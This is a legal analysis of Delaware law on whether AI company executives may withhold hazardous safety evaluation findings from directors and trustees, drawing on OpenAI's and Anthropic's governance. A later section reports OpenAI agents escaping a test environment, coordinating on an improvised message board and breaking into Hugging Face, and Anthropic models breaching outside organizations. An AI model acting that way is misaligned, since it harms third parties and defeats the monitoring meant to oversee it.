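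The board could give the full report to a cleared committee, made up of a few directors who have agreed to a background check and strict handling rules. "Cleared" here means vetted by the company, not holding a government clearance. For companies incorporated since July 1996, section 141(c)(2) of the Delaware Code allows a committee of a single director, so the report may need only one extra reader. The board could also delegate the release decision to the committee, so that whoever decides has read the report. Section 141(b) lets a company's charter or bylaws set qualifications for directors, so an AI company could require a security check before anyone joins the board. That would be much fairer than finding some directors unfit to read a dangerous test result after it arrives.

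Management's best objection is that none of these safeguards stops a director from remembering a short finding and revealing it by accident. For example, she could read in the secure room that an ordinary, widely sold ingredient can replace one that governments control, and later let it slip over dinner.

A director could memorize a short secret, but the company can easily redact it and show her the rest of the report. A long protocol is harder to redact without losing the report's substance, but it is also much harder to memorize, so a secure reading room works better. A company that uses both methods has covered most cases. The hardest case is when the conclusion itself is dangerous. The board still has to hear it, because it can't decide how to respond to a finding it doesn't know about.

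The four methods also work well together. Every director could receive a candid memorandum on how serious the risk is. An expert or a small committee could read the full report and check the memorandum against it. Any other director who wanted more could read a redacted version in the secure room and ask for specific deleted passages if she had a reason. Given this option, management would struggle to argue that refusing her altogether was the only safe choice.

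### Where an officer might find the authority

The law is most relevant to the claim that officers may make this judgment. Management could try to support that claim in four ways.

#### An improper purpose

Under section 220(d), the corporation can defeat a director's demand by proving that her purpose is improper. The danger of a document is not evidence of why she wants to read it. If she wants to read a report to decide whether to vote for a launch, her purpose is the same whether the report describes a software bug or a deadly pathogen.

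Management might therefore ask a court to recognize danger to the public as a separate ground for refusal. That ground is not among the three limits Laster listed in the Morgans case, and nobody raised it in the disputes at Morgans, CBS, WeWork or Suburban Waste. A company that relied on it would have no support from those cases, though they don't show that every Delaware judge would reject it.

There is a serious argument for the new ground. When Delaware judges say that fear of a leak doesn't justify refusing a director information, they add that the company can sue her if she misuses it. Laster thought the prospect of such a suit also discourages directors from asking for information they don't need. This reasoning makes sense for a debt restructuring or a customer list, where money can repair most of the damage, but much less sense for a weapon. No award of damages would undo an epidemic,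 and the director couldn't pay it.

A court might well accept that reasoning and still order the company to show her the report. If suing after a leak is a poor remedy, the natural answer is to prevent the leak with a secure room and redactions. The argument would justify complete refusal only if no precautions were good enough, and management will struggle to prove that.

#### Conditions on her inspection

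Management's most promising option is to ask the Court of Chancery to use its power to set "limitations or conditions" on a director's inspection. The word "limitations" could cover what she sees as well as how she sees it, so a judge could order the company to produce the report without the appendix. A chief executive who asked for such an order, with evidence from the head of testing, would have a good chance of getting at least part of it.

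But this power belongs to the court. Management might claim a similar power for the company under section 220(b)(3), which since 2025 has allowed a corporation to impose "reasonable restrictions on the confidentiality, use, or distribution of books and records". The quoted words don't mention stockholders, though the rest of the statutory sentence does. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) also didn't limit the power to restrictions on stockholders when they summarized the amendments, which Zeberkiewicz had helped draft.

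The argument has three weaknesses. The provision is in the subsection on stockholders' inspection rights, and directors have a separate subsection. It lets the company restrict how a reader uses or distributes a document, which presupposes that she can read it. And it covers only "books and records", which do not include an evaluation report that never reached the board, so it wouldn't apply to the report even if it covered directors.

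Management also has a practical reason to keep the dispute out of court. If the director sues, her lawyers, the company's lawyers and the court may all have to learn something about the report. A chief executive whose main concern is limiting the number of readers would do better to let the director read the report in a locked room.

#### Authority from the board or the charter

The chief executive may point to a security policy that lets him decide who inside the company may open sensitive files, but such a policy governs the staff. Only very clear wording would show that the directors also meant to let him decide what they could read. In the WeWork case, Bouchard held that management alone can't restrict directors' access to legal advice.

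A company could try to go further by putting the arrangement in its charter. The charter might give a safety officer sole control over hazardous findings, and under section 141(a) that officer would also take on the board's duties to that extent. Investors could at least see such a clause before they bought shares.

A charter clause on dangerous information still might not defeat a director's demand. Many sections of the Delaware statute apply "unless otherwise provided" in the charter, but section 220(d), which gives the right to "any director", contains no such words. A director could argue that a charter may change who manages dangerous information without changing who may inspect it. It is uncertain how a court would resolve that, and the company in the example has no such clause.

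#### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Only public benefit corporations can use the remaining argument. They must balance profit, their stated benefit and the interests of the people they affect, who include anyone who might die in a biological attack. Management could argue that section 365(a) requires it to weigh those people's safety against one director's wish to read a report.

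But Section 365 of the Delaware Code gives this balancing to "the board of directors" and doesn't mention officers. If the chief executive is also a director, he has one vote. When he withholds the report, he decides alone a matter that the statute assigns to the whole board, and he deprives the other directors of the information they need to decide it.

Section 365(b) weakens another argument the chief executive might make, that he owes a superior duty to the public. An agent need not tell his principal something if he owes such a duty to somebody else. Under section 365(b), however, the company's public benefit status gives its directors no duty to the members of the public whom its conduct affects. The section doesn't mention officers, but it would be strange if the same status gave the chief executive a duty to the public strong enough to override his duty to the company.

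Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that, until 2026, no Delaware court had explained what section 365 requires of directors. The first case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students coming to North America. In January 2025 it was short of cash, and its loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of the month. Two investment funds already held about a quarter of its shares and nearly $109 million of its debt. They offered $20 million in new funding on terms that would let them convert the old debt into stock and own almost 85 percent of the company.

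A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers, and approved the deal. Other stockholders sued the committee, saying its adviser had canvassed the market poorly.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed the suit under section 365(b)'s safe harbor for informed and disinterested balancing decisions. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, so the main question was whether it had been informed.

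The statute doesn't define "informed". Cook applied the ordinary rule that directors must inform themselves of all the material information reasonably available to them. He reasoned that directors of a public benefit corporation must learn more because they have more interests to balance. A stockholder who says the directors failed to inform themselves reasonably must address all three interests in section 365(a). The MPower stockholders had complained only about the search for a better price, which concerns just one of those interests.

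This reasoning makes it harder for a chief executive to justify keeping a safety finding from his board. If directors must inform themselves about the people their company affects, a test result showing that the product could help kill those people is among the most material information they could receive.

A stockholder would still find it hard to win on this basis. Read literally, Cook's reasoning might defeat a complaint that mentioned only the danger to the public, just as it defeated one that mentioned only the price. A careful stockholder would therefore argue that the hidden finding mattered to all three interests, since a catastrophe would also ruin the company's shares and defeat its stated purpose. Cook left open how strict the test for "informed" should be. Under the more lenient test, the stockholder would have to show gross negligence, and directors whom the chief executive misled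 may not have been reckless.

Cook also faulted the MPower stockholders for not using section 220 to look for evidence before they sued. A stockholder of an AI company probably couldn't get a report that the board never received, so his best evidence might be that the minutes don't mention the report.

Section 366 also requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders, at least every two years, a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the goals and how to measure them, and the statement must include objective facts about whether the company met them. An AI company whose measures included the safety of its models could hardly prepare an honest statement if the directors approving it didn't know about the worst test result.

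The board itself could use section 365 differently, to protect its own decision about how widely to circulate a hazardous report. That is arguably a balancing decision, and Simmerman and colleagues expect informed and disinterested boards to have "significant protection and flexibility" in making such decisions. A board that heard how serious the finding was and then sent the full report to an expert and a small committee should be fairly safe from liability. This protection shields directors from claims that they breached their duties, but it doesn't cancel another director's right to inspect records.

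### What the outside director should get

In the running example, the chief executive was wrong to refuse. The director asked for a particular report about a product the board oversees, she has no conflict of interest, and nothing suggests that she has misused information. The danger of the contents doesn't make her purpose improper. The chief executive also had no authority to decide the matter alone, whether or not the company is a public benefit corporation.

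He should also have told the board about the finding without waiting for her to ask.

The director probably can't insist on a copy to take home. If the dispute reached the Court of Chancery, the judge would most likely order the company to let her read the report on its premises, with the conclusion, severity rating, method, safeguard results and any dissent unredacted. The judge might let the company withhold the model's answers and the successful prompts, at least until she explained why she needed them, and might let a qualified expert read them for her. These are predictions, because no judge in the cases discussed has ruled on a report of this kind. The prediction that she would see the substance of the report is much safer than the one about the prompts and answers.

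The two sides can reach this result without going to court. The chief executive could offer these terms on the day the director asks, and the director would have little reason to refuse them.

### If the facts were different

**The director has leaked before.** This change helps management most because it replaces a general fear with evidence about her. Laster thought such evidence might have changed the result in the Morgans case, and he cited a 2006 decision in which a director had an improper purpose. That director represented a stockholder that wanted to sell its shares and was going to pay him a percentage of the price. LeGrow refused the demand Louis Bizzari made as a director, largely because of what Bizzari had already done.

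If her chance of leaking the report were 20 percent, adding her to the six employees would raise the overall chance of a leak from 5.9 percent to nearly 25 percent.

Much would depend on what she leaked and to whom. Passing an earlier evaluation to a competitor would be a strong reason to refuse her. Telling a journalist about the chief executive's salary would show poor judgment but reveal little about how she would handle a biological hazard. If she had reported a concealed danger to a regulator, management might call that a leak, but a court could see it differently. Jose Mellado won access to some of his company's records even though he had meant to share information with a state agency investigating the company.

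Even a serious leak wouldn't give the chief executive the power to decide alone. The board should consider the evidence and authorize the refusal, since the corporation has to prove an improper purpose in court. The board could also choose a milder restriction, such as letting the director hear the expert's conclusions but not read the report. If the other directors think she can't be trusted with any of it, it would be more honest to ask the stockholders to remove her. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without cause, but they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms.

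If a director asks only for the synthesis steps and shows no interest in the conclusion, the safeguards or the dissent, the chief executive is probably right to resist. The steps are the part least useful to a board and most useful to an attacker, and it is difficult to see which board decision would depend on them. According to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, the lesson of the NavLink case is that a director should tailor her request to what she really needs.

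She might have an answer if, for example, she is a virologist who suspects that the testers mistook a useless protocol for a working one, or the reverse. Checking this is a proper and serious purpose, because the severity rating depends on whether the protocol works. But an independent expert could check the protocol and report back, and a judge would probably prefer that to giving it to her. The chief executive should still take her request to the board and offer her the rest of the report.

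**The board approved the restriction.** A resolution removes the objection that the chief executive acted alone, but how much more it helps him depends on its terms. Letting every director read the report under supervision is a sensible restriction, and a court would be unlikely to side with a director who insisted on her own copy. If the resolution bars all the directors from the report, those who voted for it have chosen not to know about the company's most serious risk, and it can't easily take away the right of a director who voted against it to see the report.

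The directors also need to have known what they were restricting. Suppose that a year earlier they adopted a general policy that "hazardous technical information" would stay with named staff. They may have been thinking of pathogen sequences, and the chief executive would be reading the policy too broadly by applying it to the news that a model had failed a test. A board can validly restrict its own access to the details of a finding only if its decision is informed, so someone must first tell it roughly what the finding is.

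**The chief executive's bonus depends on the release.** This doesn't strengthen her right to the report, which she already had, but it makes his reason for refusing much less believable, because the report is the document most likely to stop the release. He may be sincere about the danger, but the directors can't tell, and a court would be slow to give him the benefit of the doubt.

His silence also begins to resemble that of the Macmillan executives, who stood to profit from the decision they let their board make in ignorance. The directors should know about both the finding and the bonus, because the bonus affects how far they can rely on his account of the risk. If he is a director, he may lose the safe harbor for his own vote, which protects only disinterested decisions. Owning shares in a public benefit corporation doesn't by itself create a conflict under section 365(c), but a payment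 he receives only if the model launches is a different kind of interest.

A chief executive in this position can simply give the report to the outside directors, or to an expert they choose, and let someone with no bonus at stake decide which lines to redact.

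## What AI companies' boards have been told

The best-known dispute between an AI company's board and its chief executive was about whether he had been honest with the directors, not whether they could be trusted with dangerous information. The evidence consists of a few company documents, some sworn testimony, and the recollections of people who took sides. Only the documents are easy to rely on, and even they mostly show what the company chose to announce.

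### OpenAI's dispute over candor

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with it. The board's announcement gave no examples to support this. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

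Helen Toner, one of the outside directors who voted to fire Sam Altman as OpenAI's CEO, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and that directors learned of it on Twitter. She must have meant the outside directors, because Altman and two other executives were also on the board. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left it unable to tell how well they worked. Her account is one participant's recollection, given a year and a half after the launch.

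Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the firing, replied that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Their argument concerns materiality, much like the one John Haley's lawyers made about his pay proposal. It has some force on whether ChatGPT could do anything newly dangerous, but less on whether directors should hear about a product launch from their own chief executive.

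Toner's complaint about safety processes is the more serious one, because a director who hears that a review took place has no reason to ask whether it happened.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the firing, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The review mainly explains why the directors acted. The published findings don't show whether what Altman told the directors about safety processes was accurate, although the review is often cited as an answer to Toner. The directors could have lost trust in him partly because of those statements, without believing that any product was unsafe.

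In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist and a director in 2023. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He did not send it to Altman, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the matter disappear. Much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati. The testimony is good evidence that the memo existed and that Sutskever sent it, but much weaker evidence that the accusations were true, since he was often repeating what others had told him.

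An executive who thought the outside directors needed to know something about the chief executive wrote to them privately because he didn't trust the normal route.

### How findings reach OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its published policy on severe risks from its models. Staff test a model, and an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

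Directors can overrule that decision through the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Under the commitments announced by the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

But the committee needs to hear about a problem before the launch. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, Peters reported for The Verge that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. In a briefing, managers choose what to include. The commitments announced in Delaware don't specify whether the committee receives the staff's full report, or what managers may remove from it. A director on the committee could still ask for the report, and if managers refused,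 she would have her rights under section 220(d).

One of the commitments goes further than section 220(d) by giving the nonprofit access to the for-profit company's research, AI models and employees to advance the mission. The nonprofit can therefore arguably arrange for a director to question the testers or try the model herself. But the access belongs to the nonprofit, not to individual directors, so a single director would probably need the support of the committee or the board.

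It has also become harder to tell who writes the findings. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents. A reorganization like this doesn't reduce what a director may see, but she would do better to name the model and the test in her request, because asking for "the Preparedness team's report" could now miss the document she wants.

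Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works in practice. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to publish much.

### How findings reach Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, calls for a risk report every three to six months. The report covers the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally. It must include test results, the safeguards in place and how well they work, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

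The procedure has four steps:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and outside experts usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models that follow from it.
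4. They then promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The directors therefore normally learn of a decision after management has made it. They can object or reverse it, but the model may already be in use. The board agreed to this, since it approves changes to the policy, and a board may delegate such decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who looked at the company's prospectus, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen an explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board.

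The one exception is when a major part of management's case for going ahead is that competitors' models already create much of the same danger, so Anthropic's own would add little. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. It makes sense to involve outside directors here, because a company under commercial pressure will find this argument very easy to accept.

Including internal feedback also helps directors. The final report might omit a reviewer's objection, but the objection should still reach the board in the accompanying comments.

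#### Whether the board's copy is complete

Anthropic allows redactions in the public version of its Risk Report and in the version it gives to all staff with ordinary clearance. The permitted reasons include protecting public safety, so the company has a written rule for information hazards. Anthropic describes no redactions for directors, who are to receive "the underlying Risk Report". It also promises to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees.

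That number would make it very hard for Anthropic's management to use the hazard argument against its board. If each reader has a 1 percent yearly chance of letting a document leak, as assumed earlier, 200 readers already create about an 87 percent chance of at least one leak a year. Adding seven directors would raise it to about 87.5 percent. The 1 percent figure is almost certainly too high for a company that chooses its readers carefully, but the directors would add little risk under any plausible figure.

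Anthropic takes a similar position on outside reviewers, whose copies of a report may be redacted only as needed to comply with legal prohibitions or protect the company's legal rights. According to a footnote, the company would not remove something merely because it is sensitive, or to reduce the risk of a leak. Management could hardly defend a stricter rule for directors, who owe the company a duty of loyalty as well as confidentiality.

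A risk report summarizes many tests, but the transcripts and detailed results of any one test may stay with the staff. A director who wanted them would have to ask, as in the biological-weapon example.

#### Findings between reports

Models come out more often than risk reports. If Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy includes a step for sending risk reports to the board, but no equivalent step for these separate analyses. Directors can read what the company publishes, but they would have to ask for anything management left out.

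The board can also learn of problems through employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not they prove correct, and must hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. These rules protect well against a manager who breaks the policy, but they may do little about one who follows it and still tells the directors less than they would want to know.

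All of this is voluntary, and the company changes it often. Anthropic (2026) lists four new versions of the policy between February and May, and the July version was the fifth of the year. One of the changes formalized regular briefings for the trust. The governance section doesn't promise the board the same, perhaps because Anthropic assumed that directors get regular briefings anyway.

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 stock market filing that its board has a safety and risk committee. This committee may be another route, but KSL does not describe what management must send it. The policy's rules on risk reports predate that disclosure and refer to the full board, not to a committee.

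| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, though the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if the case rests largely on marginal risk |
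| When directors hear | In briefings on evaluations for major releases | Promptly after management approves a risk report |
| Do they get the full report? | The commitments announced in Delaware leave this open | They get the "underlying" report, and the policy describes no redactions for them |

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were working as agents, which can take many steps by themselves, and they searched for the answers to the test.

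This dangerous-capability finding was unusual because the models demonstrated the ability on a real company. OpenAI later published a technical report that shows how far the early warnings spread within OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software, to reach the internet | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access |
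| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity | Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation; on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, and took it offline | Responders knew of the break-in, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board |
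| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resumed | The staff running them |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Apparently nobody; OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company | Investigators |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly | The Safety and Security Committee, at the latest |

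The last entry is the public announcement, in which OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their effects, and that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. OpenAI did not say when it first told the committee or when the other directors found out. The committee might have heard on July 20, or only hours before the public did.

It is even less clear whether any director heard about the June 27 alert, the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert came two weeks before the attack, and a director could reasonably have wanted to know that models under test were using a company service to move around its network. But the on-call staff may not have realized how serious the alert was. If the leaders responsible for incident response also missed the significance of the message board,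 they could not have explained it to the directors.

On this evidence, the weeks before the attack look more like a failure of reporting than a decision to hide something. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. An officer doesn't breach his duty simply because a subordinate misjudged an alert, but his conduct is harder to defend if he never set up a way for such alerts to reach him. To avoid a repeat, a board could require a report to the committee whenever a model gets out of a test environment, whether or not on-call staff think the event is important.

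#### The warnings to executives

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a September 29 New York Times article. According to the article, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they feared OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

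The Times reporters had seen messages, which are fairly solid evidence that the warnings were given. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. They had warned about weak monitoring, not an actual break-in, so the executives did not yet know that agents would attack anyone.

Still, the warnings reached people senior enough to inform the board. If they didn't, the reason the Times reported for pressing ahead, a release schedule, does not excuse keeping directors uninformed. A court might see the emails as red flags that the executives had to address or report. The executives could answer that they considered the concern and reasonably judged the monitoring adequate, but that defense would be much stronger if they had written down their reasons.

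Marcus thinks the board should be liable if it does nothing about management. Holding the directors liable would require proof of bad faith, as it did for the McDonald's directors, and the executives who received the emails would face a greater risk of liability.

If the two employees' jobs covered such risks, OpenAI would have had to share any reports they made through SB 53's anonymous channel with its directors within about three months. An email to an executive is not guaranteed to reach the directors.

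#### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behavior. Their 91-page analysis is independent, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period covers the attack but leaves out the activity in May, the alert in June and the days when management must have decided what to tell the committee.

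The limit makes sense for a study of how the agents worked together, but a director can't learn from it why the warnings stopped where they did. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The committee could also hire its own investigator, ideally one who reports to the directors and can read the messages from May and June.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company had disclosed breaches of three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The incidents dated back to April. Reuters reported a fourth breach in September.

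Anthropic's directors must have known about at least some of this by the autumn. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company's prospectus cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts with too much freedom. Anthropic submitted the filing on October 26, and federal securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a filing. Directors could also have read about the first three incidents in the press at the end of July.

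Those dates show only the latest point at which the directors could have found out. Neither the news reports nor the company's policy shows when management told them. If Anthropic's staff recognized a breach in April, a delay until late July would be serious. If they discovered the breaches only while checking old test records in July, the board may have heard within days.

The Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily have required an earlier report. A misconfigured test isn't automatically a breach of the policy, so it might not appear in the quarterly updates on noncompliance and could have waited up to six months for the next risk report. The officers' general duty to inform the board has no such timetable. A company whose model has broken into someone else's computers may face lawsuits, and directors would expect to hear about the break-in quickly whatever the policy required.

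### Refusals on grounds of danger

No director in these episodes publicly said that management had refused her request for a finding because it was too hazardous to share. Toner complained that the board was not told things and was given inaccurate information. The OpenAI employees complained that executives were in a hurry, and the open question at Anthropic is about timing.

This is only weak evidence that no such refusal has happened. A director owes the company confidentiality, so she would normally raise the matter in a private email or a closed meeting. If the chief executive refused at first but gave way after two days, there would be no public trace. If she lost the argument, the director might resign without explaining why. If management hid the finding completely, no director would know to ask for it, so management would never have to refuse.

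Outright refusals may be rare. AI companies publish a good deal about what their models can do, including in biology and cyberattack, and a manager who approves a public account of a danger can't easily argue that a director shouldn't know about it. A manager who wants to keep a finding from the board also has easier methods than refusing. He can give a short briefing, wait until after the launch to report the finding, or leave it with the staff who produced it. None of these requires him to argue that the finding is too dangerous to share with directors.

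Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, in board minutes, a director's written demand or testimony under oath. Outsiders would most likely learn of a refusal through a lawsuit under section 220(d). The Court of Chancery lets parties file sensitive material confidentially, but they normally have to file a public version as well, so the dispute would probably become public even if the finding stayed confidential.

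## Trusts, observers and advisory councils: access by agreement

If management refuses a director a report, she can rely on section 220(d). That section covers only directors, so it doesn't help others who may want the same report, such as a trustee who helps choose an AI company's directors, an investor's representative who sits in on board meetings, or a member of an expert council. They can demand only what a contract or the company's charter promises them and, if they hold stock, the limited records that the Delaware Code opens to stockholders.

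A director needs information because she is responsible for running the company and owes it loyalty. Someone without these duties has to negotiate access, and the agreement can include exceptions. The argument for withholding hazardous information is therefore much stronger against outsiders than against directors. A trustee's or observer's contract can let the company withhold anything useful to an attacker, and a court would probably enforce that clause.

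### What Anthropic's trustees may ask for

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees: Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Stubbs. The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks.

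Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described the trustees' access in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023. An agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose". The company may withhold some of it for certain purposes, such as preserving customers' confidential information or avoiding "clearly unreasonable expense or effort" that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust.

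The trust's purpose mirrors the company's stated public benefit, so a trustee who asked for the biological-weapon evaluation in the running example would easily meet that test. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to "carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks". Trustees need to see some evaluations to judge how carefully the company does them.

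Management might cite another passage in the same announcement, where Anthropic said it didn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. That could justify refusing a trustee who wanted the results of every routine test. But Anthropic also said it expected the trust to concern itself mainly with extreme events and long-range issues, so the passage is a poor reason to withhold a finding that a model has given serious help with a weapon.

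### Whether there is room for a hazard exception

The published description doesn't mention dangerous information. But the lawyers gave their two grounds for withholding only as examples, so the agreement may contain others, possibly including security.

Even if it contains no such ground, management could argue from the exception for customers, which lets the company keep information from the trustees to protect third parties. People who might die in a biological attack are also third parties, and they have far more to lose than a customer whose business plans leak.

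The trustees would answer that "certain purposes" implies a definite list, and that Delaware courts are reluctant to add terms that well-advised parties left out of a contract. Both examples are also narrow. The company can remove a customer's name and still show the trustees the rest of a document, and the expense exception applies only when the expense is obviously disproportionate. An exception wide enough to cover a whole evaluation would deprive the trust of the information it most needs.

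The trustees have the better argument for seeing the finding and how serious it is, but management has the better argument for withholding the pathogen's name and the steps for making it, which may not be "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. This conclusion rests on a lawyers' summary, and a single line in the contract could settle the matter either way.

According to the lawyers, "the company" may withhold information, but it also matters who decides for the company. Bouchard held in the WeWork case that management alone can't keep legal advice from a director. Trustees have no equivalent protection, so the agreement could leave the decision to the chief executive. The chief executive would still have to decide honestly, because Delaware law implies a promise of good faith in every contract. Citing the hazard when the real worry was that the trustees would object to the launch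 would probably breach that promise.

Anthropic's practice makes a broad hazard exception hard to defend. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust already receives the same risk reports as the board, and at least 200 employees can read them unredacted. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology, so it would be difficult to explain why he can't be trusted with what those employees can read.

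But the policy is a weaker source of access than a contract. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the early 2026 version, Mowshowitz counted the trust among the "veto points" for big advances in capabilities, but he also warned that the company could change the policy at any time. If the trustees receive a document only because the company promised it in the policy, the company could drop that promise from the next version without their consent.

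As of October 7, 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which urged the company to publish both. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing later that month, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). US securities rules require a company that lists its shares to file its charter and many of its important contracts as exhibits. Those exhibits are worth checking for the current terms before relying on the 2023 summary.

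### Notice before key actions

Anthropic's charter also entitles the trustees to some information they don't have to request. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. loops, who read the charter in force shortly before the listing, gave the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of an earlier version, found that the trust got five calendar days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock with at least half the votes.

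Advance notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect. It is much less useful for learning about a dangerous capability, because a test result is not a board action. A product launch may not count as a transfer, since the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Anthropic could therefore get an alarming test result and still release the model without having to notify the trustees under either provision.

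If the company sold a copy of the model to another company, the trustees would probably receive advance notice of the sale. The notice might not include the test results, in which case the trustees would have to request them under the information agreement.

One advantage of putting a promise in the charter rather than in a contract is that a court can set aside a corporate act that violates the charter. But the charter can change, and loops expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the listing, so these examples may no longer match the current text.

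### The trust as a stockholder

The trust holds Anthropic's single Class T share. According to the company's listing documents, this share has no economic rights and generally carries a vote only on the Class T directors. Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as "a different kind of stockholder", and as a stockholder it can ask for records under section 220 even if the information agreement doesn't entitle it to any.

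The trust's purpose in inspecting records must relate reasonably to its interest as a stockholder. The Class T share pays nothing and serves mainly to elect and remove directors, so finding out whether those directors are doing their job, or whether management keeps them informed, fits that interest well. But trustees who want to investigate wrongdoing would need some credible evidence of it, because Delaware courts don't let stockholders inspect records on suspicion alone.

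The trustees would also get very little, because the 2025 amendments usually limit stockholders to formal documents and exclude reports that never reached the board. They could see the questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence, which would help the trustees decide whom to elect. The minutes might show that the board approved a launch without discussing a finding that the trustees had already heard about.

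For the evaluation itself, the information agreement is therefore far more useful to the trustees than their stock.

### What the power to elect directors adds

The trustees' strongest means of getting information is their power to elect directors. Every director they elect has the same right to the company's records as any other director, and management can't use the limits in the trust's contract to restrict that right. Whether the director may then share the information with the trustees is a separate question. A majority of the board can also order management to produce the report without anyone having to sue.

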